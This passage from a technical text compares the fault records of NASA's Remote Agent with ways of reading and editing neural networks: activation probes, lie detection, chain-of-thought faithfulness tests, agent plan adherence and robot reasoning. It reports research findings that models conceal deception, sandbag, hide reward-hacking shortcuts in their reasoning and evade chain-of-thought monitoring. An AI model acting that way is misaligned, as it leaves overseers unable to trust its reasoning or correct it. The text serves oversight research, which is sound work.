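The policy message lets operators restrict a device without entering a false diagnosis. In an example from Pell and colleagues, operators can declare a data recorder that shows signs of wear unusable for routine work, then usable again for an important observation. The record of its condition stays accurate, and the limit on its use is a separate entry that anyone can read and withdraw.

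The original six-day flight scenario included a correction of this kind. After ending the simulated fault in the camera's switch, ground staff were to tell Livingstone that the switch was working again. The team dropped that step from the shorter scenario because the simulated fault stayed active throughout. Updating Livingstone's diagnosis from the ground remained a formal objective. Nayak and colleagues report that the experiment met all its objectives, but they do not describe the update.

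### When the record is wrong

In the simulated camera fault, the team had deliberately given Remote Agent a false belief that people could read and that governed its actions. An unplanned mismatch occurred on Friday 21 May. Remote Agent was starting the ion engine when some supporting software failed to confirm that the engine had changed state, so Remote Agent stopped sending the start-up commands. Nayak and colleagues call this the correct response, but it left Remote Agent's recorded state inconsistent with the real state of the spacecraft. The discrepancy proved harmless and the scenario continued. A week later the team was still investigating the cause.

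A better model of the engine would probably not have prevented this, because the problem was in the information reaching Remote Agent. But the explicit record made the error easier to describe, since engineers could compare what the software had recorded about the engine with what the spacecraft was doing and say exactly where the two differed. This would have been harder if the software had only behaved as though the engine were in another state, without recording that state.

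Livingstone also cannot identify a fault that its model does not contain. Suppose a valve leaks slightly when closed, but its model has no mode for leaking. The designers anticipated such cases by giving components an "unknown failure" mode, which has no constraints and so fits any behaviour. Livingstone can then report that the valve has failed without specifying how, which is a useful warning but gives the planner no basis for predicting what the valve will do. If a combination of known faults elsewhere also fits the readings and is more probable, Livingstone will diagnose a failure in the wrong component.

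The system gives no warning about faults in anything its model leaves out. The model did not cover the executive's code, so during Tuesday's deadlock every entry for the engine could have been correct while the plan made no progress. Bernard and colleagues describe the search as complete "with respect to the models used", so an all-healthy display does not prove that nothing is wrong.

### Reading a belief from activations

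A learned controller might also need to work out whether a switch has stuck, and the evidence for its conclusion would be spread over many activations. To build a probe, researchers run the network on thousands of cases in which they know the answer and record its activations each time. They then fit a small model to predict the answer from the activations. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, calculates a weighted sum:

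*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of fitted weights and *b* is a constant. If *s* is positive, the probe outputs "stuck". Otherwise, it outputs "working". The researchers check the probe on cases they did not use for fitting.

High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information. It does not show that the network uses it. The more important test is to change the decoded belief and see whether behaviour changes with it. For a linear probe, researchers can replace *h* with

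*h*′ = *h* − 2*s* *w* / (*w* · *w*)

which turns the score *s* into −*s* and leaves everything perpendicular to *w* alone. If the network has been treating the switch as working, it should now act as though the switch were stuck, for example by cutting power further upstream. If nothing changes, the probe may have found an unused copy. If the network behaves erratically, the edit may have pushed it into a state that it never reaches on its own. A control edit of the same size in a random direction helps to distinguish a changed belief from ordinary damage.

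In an early example of this test, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on lists of moves from about 20 million randomly played games of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The network, Othello-GPT, learned to predict legal moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, they report that probes with an extra layer could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with an error of about 2%, while linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong.

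The team then altered the activations so that the probes decoded a different board, for instance with one disc changed from black to white. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the decoded board was binding in the sense used for plans. This happened even for positions that cannot arise in a legal game, so the network was not simply recalling similar games.

The linear probes failed because they classified discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network recorded each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for those categories worked very well, and simple linear edits changed the predicted moves. Anyone who had tried only the black-and-white probes might have concluded that the network barely tracked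 the board.

Othello has a definite board, whereas a spacecraft's software is often unsure of the hardware's condition. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for beliefs that include uncertainty. They used artificial processes that move between hidden states and produce a visible symbol at each step. An ideal observer gives each hidden state *i* a probability *b*(*i*) and revises these after seeing a symbol *x*:

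*b*′(*j*) = Σᵢ *b*(*i*) × *P*(*x*, *j* | *i*) / *P*(*x*)

*P*(*x*, *j* | *i*) is the chance that a process in state *i* produces *x* and moves to *j*, and *P*(*x*) is the overall chance of seeing *x*. Livingstone roughly performs one such step when it chooses between the switch and the sensor, except that it keeps only the leading explanations.

When a process has three hidden states, each set of probabilities over them is a point in a triangle. For one of the processes, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained small networks only to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from the activations to the triangle. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. They also distinguished beliefs that gave the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones.

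This result suggests that a network may represent its uncertainty more fully than Livingstone's short list of explanations does. The main evidence is how well the activations fit known probabilities, which is less direct evidence than the Othello edits that the network uses this information. The researchers could also calculate the right answer because they had designed the process. Nobody has equivalent answers to check against for a language model reading email or a network flying a spacecraft.

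### Probes for truth and deception

Operators of a language model may want to know whether it represents its own statement as false. Azaria and Mitchell (2023, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*) trained a small classifier on activations from true and false sentences and tested it on unseen topics. The classifier averaged 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the language model.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that similar classifiers could fail on sentences containing "not". A probe that tracks truth should give opposite answers to "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but one that has learned which words tend to occur together in true sentences may give the same answer to both. Better training data can fix this particular failure, but operators would need to know about it first.

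Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) came closer to practical monitoring in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained probes on simple cases, such as responses from a model instructed to be honest or dishonest, then tested the probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test of its abilities. The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with scores of 0.96 to 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

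These figures are impressive, but the probe would still be difficult to use day to day. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe that catches 95% would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive responses in a set of 100,000, along with about 1,000 of the 99,900 honest ones. Fewer than one alarm in ten would be genuine. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence. But their probes did carry over from simple instructions to more realistic deception, which is better than the trouble with "not" would suggest.

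### A probe can learn its teachers' mistakes

Researchers train a probe on examples that someone has to label, which causes a deeper problem than occasional errors. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, named it *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people watch by camera. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the picture looks normal. The owners want to learn about the theft from the system's internal state, which may reflect it.

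The owners could train a reporter, which may be a probe or a larger network, to answer "Is the diamond there?" from the system's activations. The training answers come from people who watch the video. A reporter that translates the system's own representation of the diamond would score well, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two give identical answers whenever the people are right, so the training score cannot distinguish them. Their answers differ when the video misleads people, which is when the owners need the reporter.

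The same problem can arise with the spacecraft switch. If engineers label their examples using the position sensor, a probe may learn to predict the sensor's reading instead of the switch's true state. When the sensor sticks at "on", the probe will then also output "on", even if the network has worked out from the electrical current that the switch is off. Engineers could avoid this by simulating sensor faults and labelling each case with the true state, but only for faults they have thought of. The writers of Livingstone's models faced the same limit.

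Some researchers have tried to manage without labels. One method looks for a direction in the activations that gives consistent answers to a statement and its opposite, on the reasoning that truth has this property. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that opinions can be just as consistent. When they added the opinion of a fictional character, Alice, to each text, the method could pick out her opinion instead of the correct answer.

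Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) report more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes in the middle layers usually recovered the correct answer anyway. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% on questions harder than those used for training. The models had learned their errors through a short round of extra training, which may have left the correct answer unusually easy to find. Probes might work less well on a system that had learned to deceive over a long period.

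### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took another approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize" (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures how a model's activations affect what it eventually writes and averages the effect over many contexts.

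The representations it finds form what the team calls the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache place it in a band of the network's intermediate layers in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The name "global workspace" comes from a theory that a small share of the human brain's activity becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a person who can describe an image in her mind but not the circuits that adjust her posture.

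Operators can use the lens without deciding whether what it shows resembles consciousness. It starts from effects on the model's output and doesn't rely on human labels, so it avoids learning labellers' mistakes. It also relates activations to behaviour from the start, whereas a probe needs a separate test for that.

The method's design also limits what it can show. It averages over many contexts, so an operator cannot assume that a concept plays its usual role in a particular case. It looks for what the model could put into words, so it may miss information that affects an action but that the model cannot report. If something like the posture circuits caused a network to keep an engine running, the J-space could be perfectly readable and contain nothing about that cause.

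There is still little independent evidence on the lens. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who work on the workspace theory, wrote their commentary after several exchanges with Lindsey, while the Anthropic team was revising its report partly in response to their questions. Their involvement was expert review rather than replication by another laboratory.

### Comparing an entry in a record with a decoded belief

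| | Livingstone's record | A belief decoded from a network |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Components and modes that engineers named in advance | Properties that researchers choose to look for, or concepts the model can put into words |
| Completeness | Every component in the model, and nothing outside it | Unknown |
| Overruling it | One message with documented effects | An edit to the activations, whose effects researchers have to test |
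| Evidence that the reading is right | The planner and executive act on the same diagnosis that operators read | Accuracy on new cases, and changes in behaviour after an edit |

An operator can conclude more when Livingstone reports no fault than when a network's probes report none. If Livingstone's record lists no fault in a valve, the operator knows that the search covered the valve and which faults it considered. If no probe reports a fault, the network may have detected none, or it may represent the fault in terms that nobody has tried, as happened with the discs in Othello-GPT. However, a network's vocabulary is not limited to the faults that engineers listed before launch, so it could in principle represent the leak that Livingstone can only label as unknown.

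Overruling a network's belief is also less precise than overruling a planner's. A health update changes one entry in the planner's state and remains in force, whereas an edit to a network's activations normally has to be repeated every time the network runs, and it may affect other beliefs that depend on the same activations. In Othello, the researchers could check every predicted move against the rules after each edit, but a general agent has no equivalent set of rules.

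Whether a system holds a belief and whether that belief is true are separate questions. Livingstone's operators could concentrate on whether it was true. If the record showed an open valve and other telemetry showed a closed one, either Remote Agent or the telemetry was wrong. When operators read a network with a probe, it is also possible that the network represented the valve correctly and the probe misread it. An operator who then "corrected" the network would give it a false belief.

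Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping important beliefs outside the network. The networks that flew on Astrobee and InnoCube received their pointing or position errors as numbers from other software. Operators could read those numbers, compare them with other measurements and, with suitable software, overwrite them, though they would still need to test that the network responds to each number. This arrangement suits a controller with a few dozen inputs, but a system that infers the state of the world from raw images or long documents has no separate numbers to overwrite.

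## Does a language model's stated reasoning tell us why it acts?

Unlike InnoCube's network, a language-model agent can give its operators reasons in ordinary words. How much these reasons help depends on how they are connected to the action. For example, an agent might write, "The camera is cold, so heat it until 8:25 and then take the picture." If a separate program controls the heater by following this sentence, the sentence is a plan, and editing the time changes the heating. If the model writes the sentence as its chain of thought and then writes the heater command itself, the sentence can influence the command, but the model can still switch the heater off at 8:10. If the model writes the sentence only at noon, when an operator asks why the heater ran, the sentence cannot have affected the heating.

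Only a plan that a separate program executes is guaranteed to determine what the system does. A language model's chain of thought may also determine its actions, but researchers have to test this by experiment. An explanation given after an action can't have determined it, though it may still be accurate.

### Planting a hint

A rationale is *faithful* if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer or action. A faithful rationale can describe weak reasoning, as when a model copies a professor's answer and writes that it is doing so.

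Researchers can rarely observe the whole process that produces a model's answer, so they set up tests in which they know one of the causes. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice chemistry question. The researchers ask again, adding a line used in several of these tests: "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)." The model now answers A. Only the hint has changed, so it very probably caused the switch.

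The researchers then read the chain of thought. If it works through the options, finds a chemical argument for A and never mentions the professor, they judge it unfaithful. If it gives the professor's opinion as a reason, they judge it faithful. If the model had stayed with C, they would have left the run out, because the hint had no visible effect. The result is a rate:

faithfulness = runs that mention the hint / runs in which the hint changed the answer

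*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this kind of test in 2023. They put biases into prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers, and found that these shifted the models' answers but that the models' reasoning did not mention them.

The other main test changes the written reasoning but not the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked a model what share of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own four or more. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. They then changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer. The edit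 changed the model's answer, so on this question the answer depended on the written reasoning.

A language model's stated reasoning affects its answers more on some questions than on others. In tests by Lanham and colleagues, the written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without any reasoning, the model already got 96% of the easiest science questions right, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, which counts against the idea that the model only needed extra computing time. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which counts against the idea that the model was hiding information in its phrasing. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

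### What reasoning models leave out

Since those experiments, developers have built *reasoning models*, which they train to write long chains of thought before answering. For much of this training, they reward correct answers without grading the reasoning. As a result, the text reflects the model's computation somewhat more closely.

| Researchers | Model | How often it mentioned a hint that influenced it |
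|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2025), reported by Young | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), reported by Young | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans (2025) | DeepSeek's non-reasoning model | 7% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of 12 models | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of 12 models | 89.9% |

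The comparison within *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) is good evidence that reasoning models mention hints more often than non-reasoning models. The exact percentages are less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 59% in another, with different sets of hints. Young found that the rates also depend on how the texts are classified. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 influenced answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

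How often a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. The models Young tested mentioned hints about consistency 35.5% of the time, the lowest rate of six categories. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An operator who saw only the 94.6% figure would greatly overestimate how much the reasoning reveals.

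People who see only the final answer learn even less about why the model gave it. In a cruder count based on keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought and 28.6% of answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information in their answers, but answers are also much shorter than the reasoning and have to leave most of it out.

Young reports a result from Chen and colleagues that should probably worry operators most. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints learned to do so, but mentioned it less than 2% of the time. The hidden influence here was a shortcut to the reward, which is much closer to the behaviour an operator would want to catch than a professor's opinion is.

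Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests are too harsh because they treat incomplete chains of thought as unfaithful. A large network's computation can't fit into a few paragraphs, so any chain of thought will leave something out. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned the hints more often when allowed longer outputs, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

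This is a fair criticism of the label "unfaithful", but it improves the models' reputation more than it helps operators. An incomplete record is still a problem if it omits the reason for the action. Unlike Livingstone's model, a chain of thought also doesn't come with a list of what it covers.

Hint-based tests may also be becoming less useful for some models. The forum post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* argues otherwise, but it quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used planted clues much less than earlier models. If a model ignores a hint, the test can't show whether its reasoning would have disclosed the hint's influence.

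### Unfaithful reasoning without a hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that made the same comparison in opposite directions, so the right answer was yes to one and no to the other. They asked each of 15 models every question several times.

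One pair of questions concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. It did so in 198 of 200 runs. When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the published example, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. An operator who read only one of these arguments would have no cause for suspicion.

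Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model did far better on one version than on the other and its errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to that type of question. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning limit. Claude did slightly worse with a much longer limit, partly because it invented reasons for answers it had previously declined to give.

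These rates are much lower than those from hint tests, but they can't be compared directly. A hint test counts only the runs in which the hint worked, while Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all the questions. Their test also detects only one kind of mismatch. They acknowledge that the results might instead arise because a question's wording affects which facts the model recalls, though they found signs of the bias in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

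### A sum done one way and described another

In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some activations represent a rough estimate that the sum is near 92. Others act like a memorised table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together these produce 95. When the researchers altered the table-like part in a related example, the last digit of the model's output changed as they expected, so the model uses that part.

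They then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, the method children learn at school. The researchers checked the computation in this longer exchange too and found that the model had still used the estimate and the table. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations but learned to do them by a separate process. Its explanation is therefore better evidence of how people describe addition than of how the model adds.

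The model had answered in one word, without a chain of thought, so this finding is about an explanation given afterwards. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) includes cases in which the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. When it found the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see the intermediate step, the square root of 64, in its activations. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to that answer.

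Tracing of this kind took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words, and captured only a fraction of the computation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that interpretability tools were no better than reading the transcript when evaluators tried to explain models' behaviour on more natural prompts. It also found chains of thought that gave no false reasons but left out so much that a reader could not have predicted the model's action from them.

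### When the model has to write it down

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks that a model can do without written reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that harder tasks are different because of the design of the *transformer*, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models.

A transformer processes each word, or piece of a word, through a fixed series of layers. Information can pass from earlier words to later ones, but within the network it moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only if the model writes it down and then reads it as input. Suppose a network has 60 layers and a problem takes 200 steps, each of which depends on the one before. Even if every layer completed a step, the network could not finish in a single pass, so it has to write intermediate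 results and use them in later steps.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports Emmons and colleagues' (2025) finding that, on sufficiently difficult tasks, a model's written reasoning becomes a necessary part of its computation. On such tasks, faithfulness matters less than *monitorability*, which is how well a person or program can detect a given kind of behaviour by reading the chain of thought.

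METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* shows how far a model's stated reasoning can differ from the reasons for its answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics problems that they could not solve, together with clues of varying difficulty. One example is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", which gives 23. METR judged the reasoning by a strict standard, which requires the model to mention the clue, and a relaxed one, which requires only that it show the main steps of working the clue out.

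| The chain of thought | Strict standard | Relaxed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes the multiplication of 8 and 2 to a dream, then adds 7 | Unfaithful | Faithful |
| Mentions an image that seems to indicate 23 | Faithful | Faithful |
| Attributes 23 to divine inspiration | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

A reader would not accept the dream as an honest explanation but can still see that the model is doing a sum unrelated to the problem. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. By the strict standard, models were unreliable even on these clues.

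METR also had another model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the first model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. If one run in 100 used a clue, about four flags in five would be false alarms, which operators could tolerate if flags were quick to check. To get enough data, METR prompted the models in an unnatural way that made them use the clues. This may have made the models more open about using them, though modest attempts to make models conceal their reasoning did not overturn the results.

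*LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, a forum post that repeated Emmons and colleagues' work with newer models, found a similar split between simple and complex hints. Every model followed simple hints without disclosing it more often than chance would explain, by 3 to 38 percentage points, with GPT-5.5 the highest. With complex hints, the rate fell close to the no-hint level.

These results are a good reason to read the chain of thought, but Korbak and colleagues point out limits. A model that has to write down some of its reasoning can leave out the rest, so the text could contain harmless steps while a harmful intention stays in the activations. Some dangerous actions, such as deleting a file with one command, need little reasoning, and a policy that runs an engine may never face a problem that needs 200 steps in a row. Developers could also lose the benefit of reading the chain of thought by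 training models to make their reasoning look good, or by building networks that pass intermediate results along as numbers instead of words.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra suggested that the benefit was shrinking. It reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that instructed it to. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes a stronger description from OpenAI's detailed safety document, a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

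OpenAI adds that its evidence comes largely from those adversarial tests, that it saw no sign of coded messages in the text, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Both findings may well be true, but an operator should interpret them together. We would expect a monitor to raise fewer warnings about a better-behaved model, but also about one whose reasoning reveals less. To the extent that the monitor depends on the chain of thought, it can't tell these apart. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check models beyond reading their reasoning.

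### Agents that depart from their plans

Someone supervising an agent needs to know whether its next commands will match the steps it has written. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) measures this as *plan adherence*, the share of the still-needed steps that an agent completes before it runs out of its allowed interactions. Suppose an agent plans to warm the camera, turn the mast, take a picture and send it to Earth, but the camera is already warm, so only the other three steps count. If the agent turns the mast and takes the picture but never sends it, its adherence is two-thirds.

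The measure depends on how many steps the plan has and how many interactions the agent is allowed, so an agent with low adherence may have run out of interactions rather than disregarded its plan. Adherence is particularly informative on websites, where one missed step can make the next impossible.

Operators can also write the plan themselves and give it to the agent. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which four language models tried to repair software under eight variations of a plan. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines from their training, which were often incomplete or inconsistently applied. A poor plan hurt performance more than having none, so the agents must have used the text to some extent. Adding relevant early stages to the plan could also make results worse, particularly when those stages did not fit the model's own way of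 solving the problem.

Remote Agent's executive abandoned a plan it could not carry out, whereas a language-model agent that can't or doesn't follow a step usually writes a different command. The operator has to notice that the command doesn't match the step, which is easier to miss when the run still succeeds.

### Robots that write before they move

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that receives camera images and an instruction in words and outputs a robot's movements. Some of these models write a short piece of reasoning first, and their developers often present this text as a way for people to understand or correct the robot. For a given image, the model's behaviour has two parts:

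P(text, movement | image) = P(text | image) × P(movement | text, image)

The image appears in the last term alongside the text, so the network can choose a movement directly from the image, regardless of the text it has just generated. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define strict faithfulness as the absence of this direct route. Under this definition, if researchers overwrite "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right whatever the image shows.

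That standard is probably stricter than operators need. A car that has written "turn right" still has to use its cameras to avoid the kerb. Operators would want a robot's reasoning to limit its movements, as Remote Agent's plan limited the executive, but not to determine every detail.

Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models, on 200 scenes. One had learned from annotated examples, and the other had received further training that rewarded accurate driving. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The extra training often improved the car's path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that the improvement did not come through the text. But the researchers did not alter the text to see whether the path changed, so the text may still have had some effect.

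*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested whether a model's stated reasoning affects its actions by changing that reasoning. A simulated robot running a model called DeepThinkVLA received a corrupted instruction, which lowered its success rate. The researchers then replaced its reasoning with the text it had produced for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate, although the instruction was still corrupted. An operator could therefore have corrected this robot by editing its stated reasoning.

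However, *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports that the robot's movements depended on the names of objects in the text, but not on the order of the steps, words for positions, or whether the text was coherent. If an operator changed "bowl" to "plate", the robot would probably reach for the plate, but if she swapped the first two steps, she would see a clear new plan while the robot probably carried on as before. In MAPGEN, the order of activities was one of the main things people edited.

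Corrupted reasoning also hurt performance mainly in tasks where only the words specified the goal. When the scene makes the task obvious, the robot needs the text less. Language models showed a similar pattern, relying little on their reasoning when questions were easy.

Training also affects how closely a model's stated reasoning is connected to its actions. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) reports that when a robot had only learned to imitate written reasoning, its success rate fell by 32.0 points after a change in the physical conditions, compared with 31.6 for a version with no reasoning. The developers connected reasoning and movement more closely by rewarding the whole sequence of both for completing the task. Foutter and colleagues instead trained a second model to check whether each part of the reasoning fitted the scene, the previous part and the movement, and rewarded the driving model for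 consistency. The driving model's responses to rare situations, such as a fallen tree in the lane, improved by a factor of 1.6 over an existing model. They point out that consistent reasoning can still be a rationalisation, if the network works out the movement separately and then generates reasoning to match.

Engineers can also use an external check to make a model's actions match its stated plan. *Do What You Say* (2025) had a robot model write a plan and propose several possible movements. A simulator predicted the outcome of each movement, a separate model compared the outcomes with the plan, and the robot performed only a movement that matched. Task success rose by 8%. The check keeps the robot to its written plan only to the extent that the simulator and the second model are right.

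*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) finds that existing driving evaluations do not directly test whether the reasoning explains the car's path. It proposes deleting the reasoning text, or replacing it with empty phrases of the same length, and measuring how the path changes. A passenger who reads "Slowing for the pedestrian" on a screen currently has little evidence that the car is slowing because of the pedestrian.

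### People rationalise too

A natural objection is that people also give reasons that did not move them. The MD-88 captain was wrong about why his aircraft had climbed too high, but we don't conclude from such mistakes that pilots' explanations are worthless. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accordingly questions how much weight to give the experiments by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues.

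The objection is right that it would be unreasonable to reject a chain of thought for leaving out some causes of a decision, since no person could report them all. A model's reasoning is even easier to test in one respect. Arcuschin and colleagues could ask a model the same question 200 times and then reverse it, whereas a person would remember the first answer and try to be consistent.

But the comparison does not make either kind of account a good basis for control. When a mistake would be serious, organisations don't rely on what staff say about their own thinking. MAPGEN's users had to defend their choices, but the rover's commands came from the approved plan, so a user who misremembered why she had moved a picture to 11:45 would not have changed its scheduled time. Since readers tend to accept a sensible-looking explanation whether or not the answer is right, a fluent rationale may do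 more harm than an awkward one.

When a system executes a plan, operators can check the plan beforehand and tell definitively afterwards whether the system kept to it. Under Remote Agent's own rules, for instance, a turn failed if it ran past its latest permitted end. A language model's account of its reasoning, like a person's, can't be checked this way unless someone builds the check.

A chain of thought can sometimes include an assumption or a rejected alternative that no plan file would contain. An operator who finds one can treat it as a lead and look for independent evidence of it.

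## Can a learned policy be edited as a plan can?

An operator who finds a bad assumption in an agent's reasoning still has to change what the agent does. With a plan, she can often do this by changing one number. MAPGEN's constrained moves and Remote Agent's goal files show what makes such an edit safe:

- The edit has a known meaning. If the operator changes a picture's start time to 11:15, the picture starts at 11:15.
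- Its effect is limited. Other activities move only when a constraint forces them to.
- A program checks the edit against the rest of the plan before the machine acts on it.
- If the request is impossible, the software refuses it and can list the constraints that clash.
- The operator can reverse the edit by going back to the earlier plan.

Neither system fully met this standard. Remote Agent's ground check could pass a goal that the onboard planner later had to drop. In MAPGEN, if dragging picture A to 11:15 pushed B to 11:45, dragging A back to 9:00 would leave B at 11:45, because no constraint would require it to move. The operator would need a saved copy to restore the old plan. Still, operators knew what they were requesting and could usually check beforehand whether it was feasible.

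### A network that plans its moves in Sokoban

Some learned policies contain plans, which provide a starting point for editing them. The best-studied examples play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of the rules. It plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets. Each of its three layers stores 32 activations for every square, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move.

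The researchers guessed that the network might represent, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The true values are known only once a game is over, so the team recorded 3,000 games and labelled the squares afterwards. They trained linear probes to predict each value from a square's activations. Each probe has only 160 parameters, so it is unlikely to be working out routes itself.

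Bush and colleagues measured the probes by their F1 score, which is 1 if a probe finds every case with no false alarms. For the player's movements, probes on the last layer scored between 0.80 and 0.84 on the four directions. Probes given only the contents of the square scored zero on three directions and 0.23 on the other. Adding the surrounding squares to the input raised the scores only to about 0.35.

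When the team drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes between boxes and targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, a method known in classical planning as bidirectional search. Some led into an obstacle at first, and the network then replaced them with longer ones.

In one set of 200 levels, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another is at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target looks like progress but blocks the corridor. The network failed every one of these levels when it had to move at once, but it solved the vast majority when the researchers made it stand still for a few turns, which gave it more computing time. In the examples they drew, the decoded route grew backward from the far end, and the planned first push changed only after the route reached the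 entrance. In a similar set of 80 levels, the network needed one extra turn to solve at least half of those with a four-square corridor, two for ten squares and three for fourteen.

### Changing the network's route

Bush and colleagues then edited these plans. To make the network represent a square as having the value *k*, they added the probe's weights for that value to the square's activations:

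*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

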